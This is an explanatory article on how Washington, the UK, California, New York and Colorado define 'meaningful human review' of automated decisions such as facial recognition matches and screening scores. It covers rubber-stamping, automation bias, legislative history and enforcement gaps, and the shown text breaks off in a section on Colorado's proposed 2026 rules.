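# Defining "meaningful human review" of automated decisions in law and policy

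## What is human review of an automated decision, and why do laws ask that it be "meaningful"?

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a computer system's output about someone, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to refuse, and can change the outcome. Governments and companies use such outputs to decide on loans, job applications, welfare claims and police inquiries, and many laws treat a decision differently if a person has reviewed it. But a person can approve outputs without looking at them. Legislators have therefore qualified the kind of review they mean, most often with the word "meaningful", and some have tried to define the term. Washington State did so in 2020 in a statute on government use of facial recognition, and California, Colorado and the United Kingdom have since written their own tests. "Meaningful human review" is review that meets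 a particular law's conditions for counting as real, which differ from law to law.

### A match at the benefits office

Suppose a woman applies to a state agency for food assistance. To check whether she already receives it under another name, a clerk uploads her photograph to a facial recognition system. The software turns her face into a template, which the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* chapter defines as a "machine-interpretable pattern of facial features", and compares it with the templates of people the agency has already enrolled, called a gallery. The chapter calls this identification, a search for an unknown person among many known ones. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether someone is a specific person.

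Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how alike two templates are. The chance that two photographs with a given score show the same woman also depends on who is in the gallery and whose photographs the agency searches, so a score of 0.93 does not mean a 93 percent chance. Someone at the agency or the vendor sets a threshold, and the system returns everyone who scores above it as a candidate list, usually with the highest score first. Some systems return a fixed number of top scorers instead. A false match is a candidate who is not the person in the photograph. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

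Suppose the gallery holds 200,000 people, and one in a million comparisons between two different people scores above the threshold. Each search then produces 0.2 false matches on average, and 10,000 applications produce 2,000. If 100 of those applicants are in fact drawing the benefit twice, and the system finds them all, the official receives 2,100 matches, of which about 95 percent are wrong. An official who has heard only that the system errs once in a million comparisons will expect nearly all of the matches to be right. Washington requires agencies to publish information on their system's rate of false matches and to explain how they will address independently determined error rates above one percent. The statute does not specify whether it means a rate per comparison or per search, and in this example the two differ by a factor of 200,000.

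So the official has a photograph, a name from the gallery and a score, and must decide whether to refuse the claim.

### Advice and decision

If the agency had set up the system to send a refusal letter for any match above the threshold, the decision would be solely automated. The system provides decision support if the official treats the match as advice and makes up her own mind. *Automated Decision Making*, a post by Binns and Gallo for the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), illustrates the difference with software that approves or rejects loans by itself and software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter. Before Washington agencies use facial recognition, they must state in a public report whether the system is "a final or support decision system".

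That statement describes how the process is designed, which may differ from what officials do in practice. An official with sixty matches to clear before lunch may click "refuse" on each without opening the photographs. Approving a system's outputs without considering whether they are right is called rubber-stamping. Binns and Gallo are clear that rubber-stamping an automated decision does not make it a human one.

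Automation bias, a more forgivable failing than rubber-stamping, is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. An official may open both photographs, notice that the enrolled woman looks ten years older, and conclude that the software must have detected something she cannot see. Or she may never open the address history, which would show the two women collecting benefits in different cities on the same day. Unlike an official who rubber-stamps, she has considered the case, but she still gets it wrong. Binns and Gallo name automation bias as one of two things that could make a complex system count as solely automated even with a person in place. The other is lack of interpretability, as with facial templates, where the official cannot tell which features produced the score. A lighter caseload might stop rubber-stamping, but it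 would not obviously stop officials from deferring to the machine.

Laws ask for "meaningful" review so that clicking "approve" without considering the decision does not count. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an ordinary decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". For the intelligence services, however, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision can fall outside that definition even if nobody uses the opportunity.

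### What the law does with a review

Human review in these statutes can be a condition for using a system, a test of whether the rules on automated decisions apply, or a remedy for someone who received an unfavorable decision. An organization's reasons for claiming that a review took place are different in each case.

In Washington State, a state or local agency may use facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as denying someone access to food, only if those decisions are subject to meaningful human review by a trained person with authority to alter them. The agency therefore needs to be able to claim review for every such decision. That requires many reviews, and the agency saves money by keeping each one short. The law's definition of meaningful human review sets no minimum for how long or how closely the reviewer must look.

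In European and Californian law, a human's part in a decision determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply at all. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places what Binns and Gallo call "very strict conditions" on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but not on systems that only support a human's decision. The UK Parliament has replaced the British version of that article, with effect from February 5, 2026. A person who faces a significant, solely automated decision in Britain now has the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights do not apply if a human took a meaningful part in the decision.

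A British benefits office that uses facial recognition may face more than a duty to provide safeguards. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as special category data. The Act bars solely automated significant decisions based even partly on such data, unless the person has given explicit consent, or the decision has a basis in contract or law and there is also a substantial public interest. If the official's involvement was not meaningful and neither exception applies, the refusal itself is unlawful.

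California applies a similar test to businesses, in regulations on automated decision-making technology that take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it together with whatever else bears on the case, and has the power to settle or alter the outcome according to what she finds.

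A business whose reviewers pass the test does not have to notify consumers before using the system, let them opt out or explain how it worked. The National Law Review describes this as an exception that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities". A consumer who never receives a notice has little reason to ask whether the reviewer did anything. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American legislation, found a cruder exemption in some bills and writes that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". Under these bills, any human review of a document, for instance in healthcare, removes the duty to disclose the use of AI.

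How much an organization gains by adding a human reviewer to avoid the rules on automated decisions depends on what those rules require. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the British reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the old regime, a company that wanted to automate a decision had to qualify for an exception or involve a human. Now it can often automate openly if it provides safeguards, which should weaken the temptation to add a reviewer in name only. That temptation remains strong for special-category data, including faces.

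In Colorado, the review comes after the decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person who suffers an adverse outcome that automated technology materially influenced may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", and the company must provide the opportunity to the extent "commercially reasonable". A tenant whom a landlord's screening software had scored badly could use this right, but the woman at the benefits office could not. The state's Department of Law considers the Act not to apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), and the Act's definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology.

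This duty begins when the rejected tenant asks for review, so a landlord does not meet it by announcing that a human looked at every application. He profits from fewer and shorter reviews, and he can make the request form hard to find, argue that review would cost too much, or have an employee reread the file and confirm the result. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that rules adopted by Colorado's Department of Law on November 19, 2026, require a company that declines review because of cost to support its position with specific evidence. Unlike the Californian consumer who never got a notice, the tenant knows that a decision went against her and has every reason to look for the mistake. She cannot sue under the Act, though, because only the Attorney General may enforce it, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT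 Act Update* (2026) describes a court order, in a suit by the AI company xAI, that delays even that enforcement.

Most of these laws use human review for more than one purpose. Britain's safeguards include a right to human intervention, which is a remedy. A Californian business can avoid offering an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. In Colorado, human involvement before the decision may also affect whether the Act applies. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, observed that the statutory definition of "materially influence" does not address the role of a human in the decision. The October draft of the rules did, allowing a company to rebut a presumption of material influence with evidence that the decision-maker independently analyzed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. If the rebuttal succeeds,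 the Act does not cover the decision and the tenant has no right to a review afterward, which gives a Colorado company, too, a reason to say that a human had already considered the case.

### What review is for

Khan gives the usual reasons for keeping a person in the process: public trust, protection against machine errors, and preservation of the "human element". These three purposes are worth separating when designing or judging a review, because a procedure can serve one and fail the others.

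The most obvious reason for human review is to correct errors. The reviewer should notice a false match and leave a true one alone, and one can in principle count how often she does both.

The value of hearing the person affected is harder to measure. Suppose the applicant has a twin sister who draws the benefit legitimately. An official could compare the two photographs carefully and still refuse the claim, because neither photograph shows that the applicant has a twin. She could explain this in one sentence if somebody asked her. The British rights to make representations and to contest a decision serve this purpose, and they have some value even when the refusal stands, because she has at least put her case to someone able to act on it.

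Review also makes someone answerable, because an identifiable person gives reasons for the refusal and bears the consequences if those reasons are bad. But Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, whose phrase "moral crumple zone" describes how workers end up absorbing the responsibility for a system's failures. An official who sees only a score and has a minute to act on it is convenient to blame, though whoever chose the threshold is more responsible than she is for the 2,000 false matches.

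The purposes can also conflict within one statute. In Britain, applicants lose the Act's right to make representations once a human has taken a meaningful part in the decision, but the Act's definition does not require that human to listen to them. A careful official who never contacts applicants might therefore improve accuracy while removing a guaranteed hearing. Other law may fill the gap. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths for local government in London, points out that many decisions outside Article 22 will still carry duties of human review and transparency, under wider data protection law or the frameworks that bind public bodies.

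### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes in advance what someone must do, and a standard, which leaves a judgment for later. Colorado's Act contains a rule that a company must explain an adverse outcome within thirty days, and a standard that it must offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". It is easy to check whether a company met the deadline, but a regulator or court has to judge commercial reasonableness after the event. The October draft of the rules listed factors to weigh, including the magnitude and reversibility of the harm, the size of the company, the marginal cost and the supply of reviewers, none of which was decisive.

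On its own, "meaningful" is a standard, not a precise rule. It covers the official who clicks through sixty matches before lunch, as well as forms of inattention that no drafter foresaw. But the agency cannot be sure beforehand that its procedure will pass, and an inspector has to reconstruct what a reviewer was thinking months earlier. A rule that each review must last two minutes would avoid both problems, but the official could satisfy it by waiting two minutes before she clicks, without examining the match.

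Statutory definitions break the standard into parts, some of which work much more like rules than others. An auditor could confirm Washington's two conditions, training and authority, from a personnel file and a job description. Colorado's definition includes a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which an auditor could not confirm from such records. The UK Parliament barely defined "meaningful human involvement", adding only that one must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. It also gave the Secretary of State power to declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Each such regulation would replace part of the standard with a rule, and organizations that want to stay outside the safeguards would learn from it exactly what they have to build.

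## What does Washington's 2020 facial recognition law require?

Washington's facial recognition law, chapter 43.386 of the state code, requires meaningful human review when agencies use the technology for significant decisions about people. The Washington State Legislature defined the phrase in one sentence as "review or oversight" by one or more people who have had the training the chapter prescribes and who "have the authority to alter the decision under review", and left agencies to work out the other details.

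### The definition and the duty

That sentence mostly describes the reviewer's training and authority, which she has regardless of how she handles a case. Only the words "review or oversight" describe her work on the case, and the chapter defines neither. "Oversight" is the looser term, since a supervisor who samples her unit's files could claim to oversee decisions she has never read.

The authority condition does not prevent agencies from delegating review to low-level employees, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) concluded that it does. An agency can give even its most junior clerk the power to reverse a match by adding it to her job description. She would meet the condition even if she were afraid to use that power against her manager's wishes.

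A separate section imposes the duty to ensure that certain decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". It covers decisions to grant or refuse someone a loan, insurance, a home, a job, medical care, a place in education or necessities such as food, along with decisions in criminal justice and any that affect civil rights. The Washington State Senate's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) omits criminal justice from this list in its summary of the enacted law, so readers might think that police decisions are covered only where they affect civil rights.

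The duty applies when an agency uses facial recognition "to make decisions". In the section on the public accountability reports that agencies must produce before using a system, the legislature wrote "make or support". An agency whose officials treat each match as advice could therefore argue that the software only supports their decisions, so the duty doesn't apply. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would let almost any agency avoid the duty.

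The phrase "subject to" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that somebody reviews every covered decision, but an agency might argue that a decision is subject to review if somebody would review it on request, as a court's judgment is subject to appeal. The legislature also did not specify whether the review must happen before the refusal letter goes out or may happen months later.

### Training in the requirement

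Agencies must periodically train everyone who operates the system or processes personal data from it. The training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, procedures for interpreting and acting on its output, and, where relevant, the meaningful human review requirement.

This last topic makes the definition circular. Reviewers must be trained on the requirement for meaningful human review, which is defined as review by people who have had this training and may change the result. An agency can still comply, because the definition isn't contradictory, but its staff can't learn from it how to review a match. Any such instruction has to come from the procedures for interpreting output, which the agency writes. The chapter sets no minimum number of training hours, no test and no interval between courses.

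State officials have added little to the statute's definition of meaningful human review. *The good, the bad, and the regulated*, a slide presentation from Washington's state privacy office, paraphrases the definition as review by at least one person who is "appropriately trained" and has authority to change the decision. The slides remind agencies to provide training on the requirement but don't suggest what it should contain.

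Vendors may end up teaching officials when to distrust the vendors' own software. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies that sell facial recognition to develop training programs, since agencies would naturally turn to them. The chapter also requires agencies that use the technology for significant decisions to follow all guidance from the developer.

### A shift of 420 matches

In the earlier example of the benefits office that searches for people claiming twice, an official has taken the required training, and a written policy allows her to overturn any match. In a seven-hour shift without breaks, she goes through 420 matches, spending 60 seconds on each, and overturns none.

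| Element of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "Review or oversight" | She looked at each match for 60 seconds | Yes |
| One or more individuals | One official did the work | Yes |
| Training under the chapter | She took a course on all the required topics | Yes |
| Authority to alter the decision | The policy let her overturn any match | Yes |

The legislature defined the whole phrase "meaningful human review," so the word "meaningful" does not add a fifth element. A court could hold that an official who never looked at the screen had not reviewed anything, but this official did look. To rule against the agency, a court would have to read a minimum amount of time or attention into the text.

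In the earlier example, 2,000 of the office's 2,100 matches identified the wrong person. She approved 420 matches, a fifth of the total, so about 400 of those were wrong. Four colleagues working at the same pace would approve the rest that day. The agency would then have met the definition in every case without correcting any of its errors.

In an office with better software, all 420 matches might be right, and changing none of them would then be the correct result. Careful work is also not enough to meet the definition. An official who spends ten minutes on each of 42 matches and finds every false one fails to provide meaningful human review if she has missed the training.

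The legislature could have distinguished between these officials by regulating the review itself, but it set no minimum time per case and did not specify what information the reviewer must have. An agency can therefore show her two photographs and a score while keeping the address history in another system. She does not have to form her own view before seeing the software's answer, and she can start each case by assuming it is right. She does not have to give reasons either, so an approval may leave no trace except a click.

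Agencies also have no duty to measure how many wrong matches their reviewers catch or how many correct matches they reject. The law requires much more testing of the software. An agency must test it in operational conditions before using it for significant decisions, and must require the vendor to make independent testing possible. If those tests reveal material unfair differences in performance between groups, such as races or age groups, the vendor has ninety days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. An agency could include its reviewers in the operational test, but the law requires it to test only "the facial recognition service".

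The chapter does require agencies to keep records sufficient for public reporting and for "auditing of compliance with the agency's facial recognition policies". An auditor would therefore compare the official's shift with a policy that her own agency wrote. If the policy requires only that a trained official review each match, a log of 420 approvals is evidence of compliance. The same log would be evidence of a breach if the policy required two minutes per match, which gives the agency a reason not to set such a minimum.

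### A different safeguard for police

The law also bars police from using a facial recognition result as the "sole basis" for probable cause in a criminal investigation, though they may combine the result with other lawfully obtained information. Probable cause is a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime, and police need it to make an arrest or obtain most search warrants.

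To meet this requirement, a detective needs other evidence, such as a witness or a phone record. Looking at the match again or asking a senior colleague to approve it is not enough. A judge can check for the other evidence by reading the warrant application, without assessing how carefully anyone reviewed the match. The agency must also tell a criminal defendant before trial that it used facial recognition, so the person with the most reason to challenge the match knows about it.

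However, the law does not require the other evidence to be independent of the match. Suppose the detective shows the matched photograph to a witness, who says it looks like the man she saw. The software selected that face because it resembled the one on the security camera, so even if the man is innocent, he will look more like the culprit than a stranger would. The match and the witness's identification may therefore both be wrong for the same reason.

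The benefits office has no such restriction and may refuse a claim on a match alone if a trained official with authority to change the decision has reviewed it. The chapter does not require the office to tell the applicant that a face match was the reason.

### Exemptions and enforcement

One exemption covers a task almost identical to the benefits office's. Washington's Department of Licensing uses facial recognition to check whether a driver's license applicant already has a license under another name. Because that system is exempt, anyone it wrongly matches has no right to human review under the chapter.

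Agencies are also exempt when a federal regulation or order requires them to use a particular system, when they work with a federal agency to fulfill a congressional mandate, and when they help a federal agency verify travelers at airports and seaports. They must report these uses to their "legislative authority". For a local agency, this is the city or county council, and for a state agency, it is the Technology Services Board. The definition of a facial recognition service excludes face scans that unlock an electronic device and some software for redacting recordings. The chapter does not cover private companies.

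An agency that had a system under contract on July 1, 2021, when the law took effect, does not need an accountability report until it renews or extends the contract. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that agencies might hurry to sign contracts before that date. The exception postpones the report, a public document in which an agency must describe its training and procedures, but the duty of human review still applies.

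The chapter names no regulator to inspect agencies, sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. An agency must submit its accountability report to the legislative authority, but does not need the authority's approval. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington wrote that if agencies ignore the law, "nothing will happen to them". That may be slightly too strong. Although the chapter itself provides neither remedy, a defendant could raise a violation at trial, and an applicant refused benefits may be able to appeal under the program's rules.

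It is hard to find out what agencies do in practice. According to the state's facial recognition page, the Technology Services Board must post the notices and accountability reports it receives from state agencies. In one such notice, *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (2023), Kehoe, the director of the state's technology agency, announced that the agency was considering optional voiceprints or facial recognition for residents who sign in to government services. He promised to follow the chapter's accountability and community engagement requirements if the agency chose facial recognition, but he did not mention human review.

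The duty would be difficult to apply to signing in. If the software fails to recognize a resident and locks her out of an application for food assistance, no official has made a decision that anyone could review. The exclusion for unlocking a device does not obviously extend to a government website. An agency could avoid the problem by offering a good alternative way to sign in, and Kehoe planned for biometrics to be optional.

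### How the clause reached the statute

Microsoft proposed "meaningful human review" more than a year before the phrase appeared in the bill. In December 2018 the company published *Facial recognition: It's time for action*, which called for legislation on the technology. It proposed that organizations using facial recognition should "undertake meaningful human review" before making final decisions in "consequential use cases", including those that might cause bodily or emotional harm or affect someone's rights, freedom or privacy. Microsoft wanted "qualified people" to make key decisions, while acknowledging that people also make errors and have biases.

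Washington legislators considered rival bills on facial recognition in 2019. Microsoft supported a general data protection bill with provisions on the technology and lobbied against a stricter bill drafted by the ACLU, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, which cited an article in Wired. The ACLU's bill would have prohibited state and local government from using facial recognition until certain conditions were met, including a report by the state attorney general showing that it matched people equally accurately across skin colors, genders and ages.

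Senator Joe Nguyen, who was also a senior program manager at Microsoft, introduced Senate Bill 6280 in January 2020. Microsoft "lobbied hard" for the bill, according to The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020). A Wired passage reproduced in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* describes two Microsoft employees sitting opposite each other at a Senate hearing. One of them, the company's senior director of public policy, testified in favor of regulating government use of facial recognition. The bill included the review duty from the beginning. The Washington State Senate's *Brief Summary of SB 6280* (2020), dated January 13, describes the duty as applying to "significant decisions regarding consumers". The word "consumers" fits a company's customers better than people applying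 to the state for food assistance.

Microsoft's 2018 proposal called for review before the final decision and covered private organizations as well as public ones. The enacted text does neither, so the company's influence does not fully explain why the clause requires so little.

Washington's House of Representatives passed a considerably stronger version on March 6, by 63 votes to 33. *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) lists the differences. A person injured by an agency's violation could have sued for an injunction, a declaration or an order compelling the agency to do its duty, and the agency would have paid the legal costs if it lost. A local council or equivalent body would have had to adopt each accountability report before the agency could use its system. Agencies would have had to publish annual reports on the "extent and effectiveness" of their use and on their compliance. Private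 companies would also have had a duty of meaningful human review, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation.

The House version added nothing to the review duty, but it would have let an injured applicant take a case like the 420 matches to a judge, who would have had to decide what "review" means.

The Senate refused the House's changes. The Association of Washington Cities (2020) urged cities to ask their legislators to remove the private right to sue. A committee of both chambers negotiated a compromise, which the Senate rejected. A second compromise passed on March 12, by 53 votes to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, without the right to sue, the annual reports or the rules for private companies. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on March 31 but vetoed a task force that would have studied the technology and recommended changes. He cited a lack of funding and suggested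 that lawmakers consult local universities, according to Duo Security's *Washington Is First State to Regulate Facial Recognition*.

### The case against the clause, and the reply

The ACLU of Washington objected that the definition was vague and that people routinely defer to computers, so reviewers would be a poor check on the software. It also argued that meaningful human review is a "deeply flawed concept" even when well defined, and that legislators should not use it to justify facial recognition in critical decisions. The legislature had set a condition on denying people food or housing because of a face match, which confirmed that agencies may do it. The ACLU feared that such weak regulations would "legitimize the infrastructural expansion" of the technology.

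If that is right, a better definition would not answer the objection and might even make the permission look more respectable. The argument depends partly on a prediction that agencies would buy more systems with the law than without it. That is uncertain, because the chapter also adds work for agencies that buy one. An agency has to hold at least three community meetings, publish its report ninety days before it starts using the system, and update the report every two years.

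Whether the review clause is a restriction or a concession also depends on the alternative to the bill. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020), Nguyen described a technology that agencies were already using "without much concern for the moral implications". Even a weak duty of review is a restriction compared with having no law. But the ACLU had supported two bills that would have suspended the technology while affected communities decided whether the government should use it at all, and the clause is a concession compared with that moratorium. Law enforcement groups had the opposite worry, and the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs also opposed the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*.

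Quartz, a business news site, asked two outside researchers about the clause. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology thought it was too vague to change much about how agencies use facial recognition, and suggested that reviewers follow guidelines based on forensic standards for comparing faces. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human reviewers at the University of Texas at Austin, said that human oversight alone guarantees nothing, because how well reviewers catch mistakes depends heavily on their time and training.

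De-Arteaga also objected that facial images are an unjustified basis for a vast number of decisions, even with a human involved. No standard of review could resolve this. Her objection is strongest when an agency wants to infer a person's character or honesty from her face. It applies less clearly to the benefits office, because whether two photographs show the same woman is at least relevant to whether she is claiming twice. Even there, a correct match establishes only her identity, and an official still has to find out whether she did anything wrong.

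Representative Zack Hudgins, who supported the bill and chaired the House committee that had strengthened it, conceded that it "isn't perfect" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*, and looked forward to working with the task force on improvements. Debra Entenman, the sponsor of one of the moratorium bills, called the agreement a "sensible compromise". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed having a real example that people could criticize from both sides, which he called "the definition of progress" in remarks quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft president calls Washington state's new facial recognition law significant breakthrough*. Microsoft had already argued in 2018 for good initial legislation that governments could improve as they learned.

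This is a reasonable way to regulate a new technology if somebody collects evidence to learn from. The House's annual reports would have supplied some, and the task force would have interpreted it. After the conference and the veto, the remaining source of evidence was an accountability report that each agency writes about itself and updates every two years. The report doesn't have to cover how the agency's reviewers perform. The state code as certified in September 2023 shows no amendments to the chapter since 2020.

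Quartz reported that after the bill was introduced in Washington, lawmakers in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota took up similar bills, again under lobbying pressure from Microsoft. According to Quartz, the human review provisions were nearly identical to Washington's, requiring that reviewers have authority to change the decision and receive periodic training in how the systems work and how to interpret their results. Spivack regarded the bills' resemblance to one another, and to what technology companies were asking for, as evidence of the companies' influence.

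## What have later American laws added to the definition?

New York, California and Colorado have each written a longer test than Washington's. All three tests require the reviewer to have authority over the decision. New York's also requires the reviewer to understand the system, California's to analyze the system's output alongside other information, and Colorado's to consider primary evidence without defaulting to the output. None of these tests had governed a real decision by late November 2026, because New York repealed its definition before it took effect and the other two apply from January 1, 2027.

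### New York's short-lived definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, on December 21, 2024. Under *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402* (2024), a state agency could not use an automated system to deliver public benefits or do anything that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare unless the system was subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review".

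New York State's definition, in *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401* (2024), followed Washington's outline but required more. Washington accepts "review or oversight", while New York required "review, oversight and control", so having a supervisor only sample files would not have been enough. Besides being trained to use the system, reviewers had to understand its "risks, limitations, and functionality".

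This added to the definition, because an official can attend a course without understanding it. The official who approved 420 face matches in one shift had taken all the required training. If she had understood that about 95 percent of the matches were wrong, she would have known that approving every one could not be right. An agency could have checked her understanding by asking her to estimate that figure. But the legislature required no such check, and it did not specify whether she had to know how the software compares faces or only how often it errs. She might also have understood the risk and approved the matches anyway because sixty people were waiting.

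The definition did not make clear whether a person had to review each decision or only oversee the process. It described control of "the automated decision-making process", but authority over "the decision under review". An agency might have argued that a team met the definition if it monitored the software and could step in at any time, even if it did not open individual files. The words "continued and operational" ruled out a single check before launch, but they did not clearly require somebody to look at each case.

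The Act's definition of a public assistance benefit left out federal programs that the state administers, which seem to include food stamps. The benefits office would probably still have needed human review, because refusing someone food has a material impact on her welfare.

On February 14, 2025, Hochul signed amendments that removed the human review provisions, as Byte Back reported, ten months before they were due to take effect. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* notes that the sponsor's memorandum cited concerns that parts of the 2024 law were unnecessarily burdensome. In December 2025, Hochul signed another law that restored a form of human review as part of the impact assessments agencies had to prepare, with a new definition in New York State's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501*. Another amendment repealed that definition in February 2026. The governor and legislative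 leaders negotiated both repeals in private, so the public record does not explain them.

The law kept its protections for public employees. Agencies may not use artificial intelligence to displace employees or to take over duties they currently perform, and the 2026 amendment extended this ban to counties, cities, towns and villages. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes these protections, argues that they prevent almost any productivity gain from AI. The protections may well keep claims officers in their jobs, but they do not require officers to question a system's output or agencies to let them do so.

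### California's test and the way out of the rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 regulations include a test of human involvement in their definition of automated decision-making technology. The regulations focus on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing, education, financial services and health care, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). A system does not count as automated decision-making technology if a qualifying human reviews its output before each decision.

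A qualifying reviewer must know how to interpret the output and must also analyze it together with other relevant information. The Washington and New York definitions lack the second requirement, so a reviewer could satisfy them by looking at the output alone. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the decision based on the analysis, so having some power to change it is not enough. Suppose a lender lets its loan officers depart from a credit score only where the software has misread a document. The lender fails the test because an officer who finds some other good reason to approve the loan cannot act on it.

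If a lender's software refuses everyone who scores below 600 and nobody looks at the applications, the rules apply. If the lender then hires a loan officer who reads each score beside the applicant's bank statements and can approve or refuse, it no longer owes any applicant a notice, an opt-out or an explanation, even though the software has not changed and the officer may follow it nearly every time. The lender may also escape a risk assessment. Legal 500 notes that California's risk assessment rules can apply to the use of this technology in significant decisions. That ground no longer applies once the system falls outside the definition.

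If an officer reviews only some of the files, the rules still apply to the other applicants. Suppose she opens the bank statements of applicants who score between 550 and 650, and the lender decides the rest on the score alone. The rules then cover everyone outside that band. But the lender must send the notice before it uses the system, when it does not yet know anyone's score, so in practice it would have to notify every applicant.

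A lender that wrongly claims human involvement has failed in its duties to every applicant the officer handled. That should worry a careful lender, and Washington's agencies face nothing comparable. But an investigator would have to find out what the officer did with the files, and the test's main verbs, such as "interpret" and "analyze", are open to argument. An officer who knows that a score below 600 means refusal can in one sense interpret the output, even if she doesn't know how often the score is wrong. It is also unclear whether reading a bank statement for ten seconds counts as analyzing it.

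California has since passed a separate law for employers, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It requires a human to "corroborate" the decision when an employer "primarily relies" on an automated system to dismiss or discipline a worker.

Corroborating a claim ordinarily means finding support for it from another source, so a manager can't just reread the system's output. The word's drawback is that it directs her toward evidence that the system was right. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for scanning too few packages. The manager finds an old complaint about his pace, treats the flag as corroborated and dismisses him. She never learns that his scanner was broken for two days, because she wasn't looking for a reason to doubt the flag.

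The phrase "primarily relies" gives employers an argument similar to the lender's. An employer can say that the manager's own impression of the worker counted for more than the score, so it did not primarily rely on the system and did not have to corroborate the score.

### Colorado's definition

Colorado legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It replaced a broader 2024 AI law that had never taken effect in its original form.

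Under the Act, the company designates a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors. The company does not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

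Colorado's information requirement is weaker than New York's. New York's reviewer had to understand the system, whereas Colorado's needs only access to information that would allow her to understand it. A landlord might comply by putting the vendor's manual on a shared drive. However, Colorado also requires vendors to give their customers instructions for monitoring the system and, where applicable, for meaningful human review.

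The duty to consider "primary evidence" is the most useful addition. The Act does not define the term, but for the rejected tenant with the bad screening score, it presumably means the rent ledger and letters from earlier landlords rather than the score computed from them. The duty covers only "available" evidence, so a landlord who bought a score and kept nothing else may have little for the reviewer to consider. It is unclear whether the reviewer must then ask the tenant for documents.

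The condition that the reviewer not default to the output addresses automation bias more directly than anything in the other laws, but it is hard to apply to a single case. If the reviewer confirms the rejection, she may have weighed the ledger and reached the same conclusion as the software. Or she may have assumed the score was right, glanced at the ledger, and found no reason to doubt it. Only the second looks like defaulting, but both reviews produce the same letter to the tenant.

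A company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Grammatically, the phrase qualifies the opportunity for review, not the definition. A landlord might therefore be able to refuse a review because it would cost too much, but a cheaper review that ignored the primary evidence would not meet the definition of meaningful human review.

The tenant can also ask how to correct wrong personal data, but the Act does not require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores. She can have the ledger fixed if it wrongly lists a missed payment, but if every entry is accurate and the software has still scored her badly, her only remedy under the Act is review.

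Several kinds of organization are wholly or partly exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. Schools covered by the federal student privacy law can use their existing procedures for correcting records and hearing appeals. Most hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, have no duty of review except toward job applicants and employees. But a hospital that uses such a system to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance must tell her how to request "meaningful human review or reconsideration, where applicable". This wording seems to allow the hospital to offer only reconsideration.

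A violation of the Act is a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, if the Attorney General considers a violation curable, he must give the company sixty days to cure it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A landlord who conducted a worthless review could presumably cure the violation by conducting a proper one, so he risks little by conducting the worthless review first. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in its first year, assuming the work would take an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

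### The proposed rules of August 2026

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed on August 11, would have added a procedure to this definition. Consumers could request a review through the same form they used to exercise their other rights, explain why they wanted the review and attach evidence.

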